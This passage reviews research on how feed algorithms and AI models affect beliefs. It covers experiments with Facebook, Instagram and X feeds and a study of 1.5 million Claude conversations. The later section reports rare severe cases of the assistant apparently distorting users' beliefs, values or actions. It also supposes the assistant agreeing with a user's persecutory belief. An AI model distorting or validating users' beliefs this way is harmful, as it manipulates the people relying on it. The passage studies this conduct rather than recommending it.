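The best-known null results come from experiments on social media feeds. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political knowledge, polarisation and other main attitudes didn't change significantly. The lack of a significant change doesn't by itself show that any effect was negligible.

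Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Meta, which owns both platforms, had taken emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in its algorithmic feed. If so, the experiment compared the chronological feed with an unusual baseline, and its result may not apply to the algorithm people normally see.

In a later experiment on X, described in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. An algorithm's influence may therefore continue after people stop using it, for example because they keep following accounts that it showed them.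 A study that only switches an algorithm off could miss influence that has already happened.

### What real conversations add

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and usually tell the AI what to argue for, while logs of real conversations show what happens when users choose the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, with higher rates on personal topics such as relationships. Some users seemed to copy messages Claude had written for them and send them unchanged.

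A rate this low would be hard to study in an experiment with a few thousand people, but many users of a popular assistant could still be affected. The logs don't show what those users would have believed or done without Claude. If someone arrives convinced that others are persecuting them and the assistant agrees, the transcript would look much the same whether the assistant strengthened that belief or left it unchanged.
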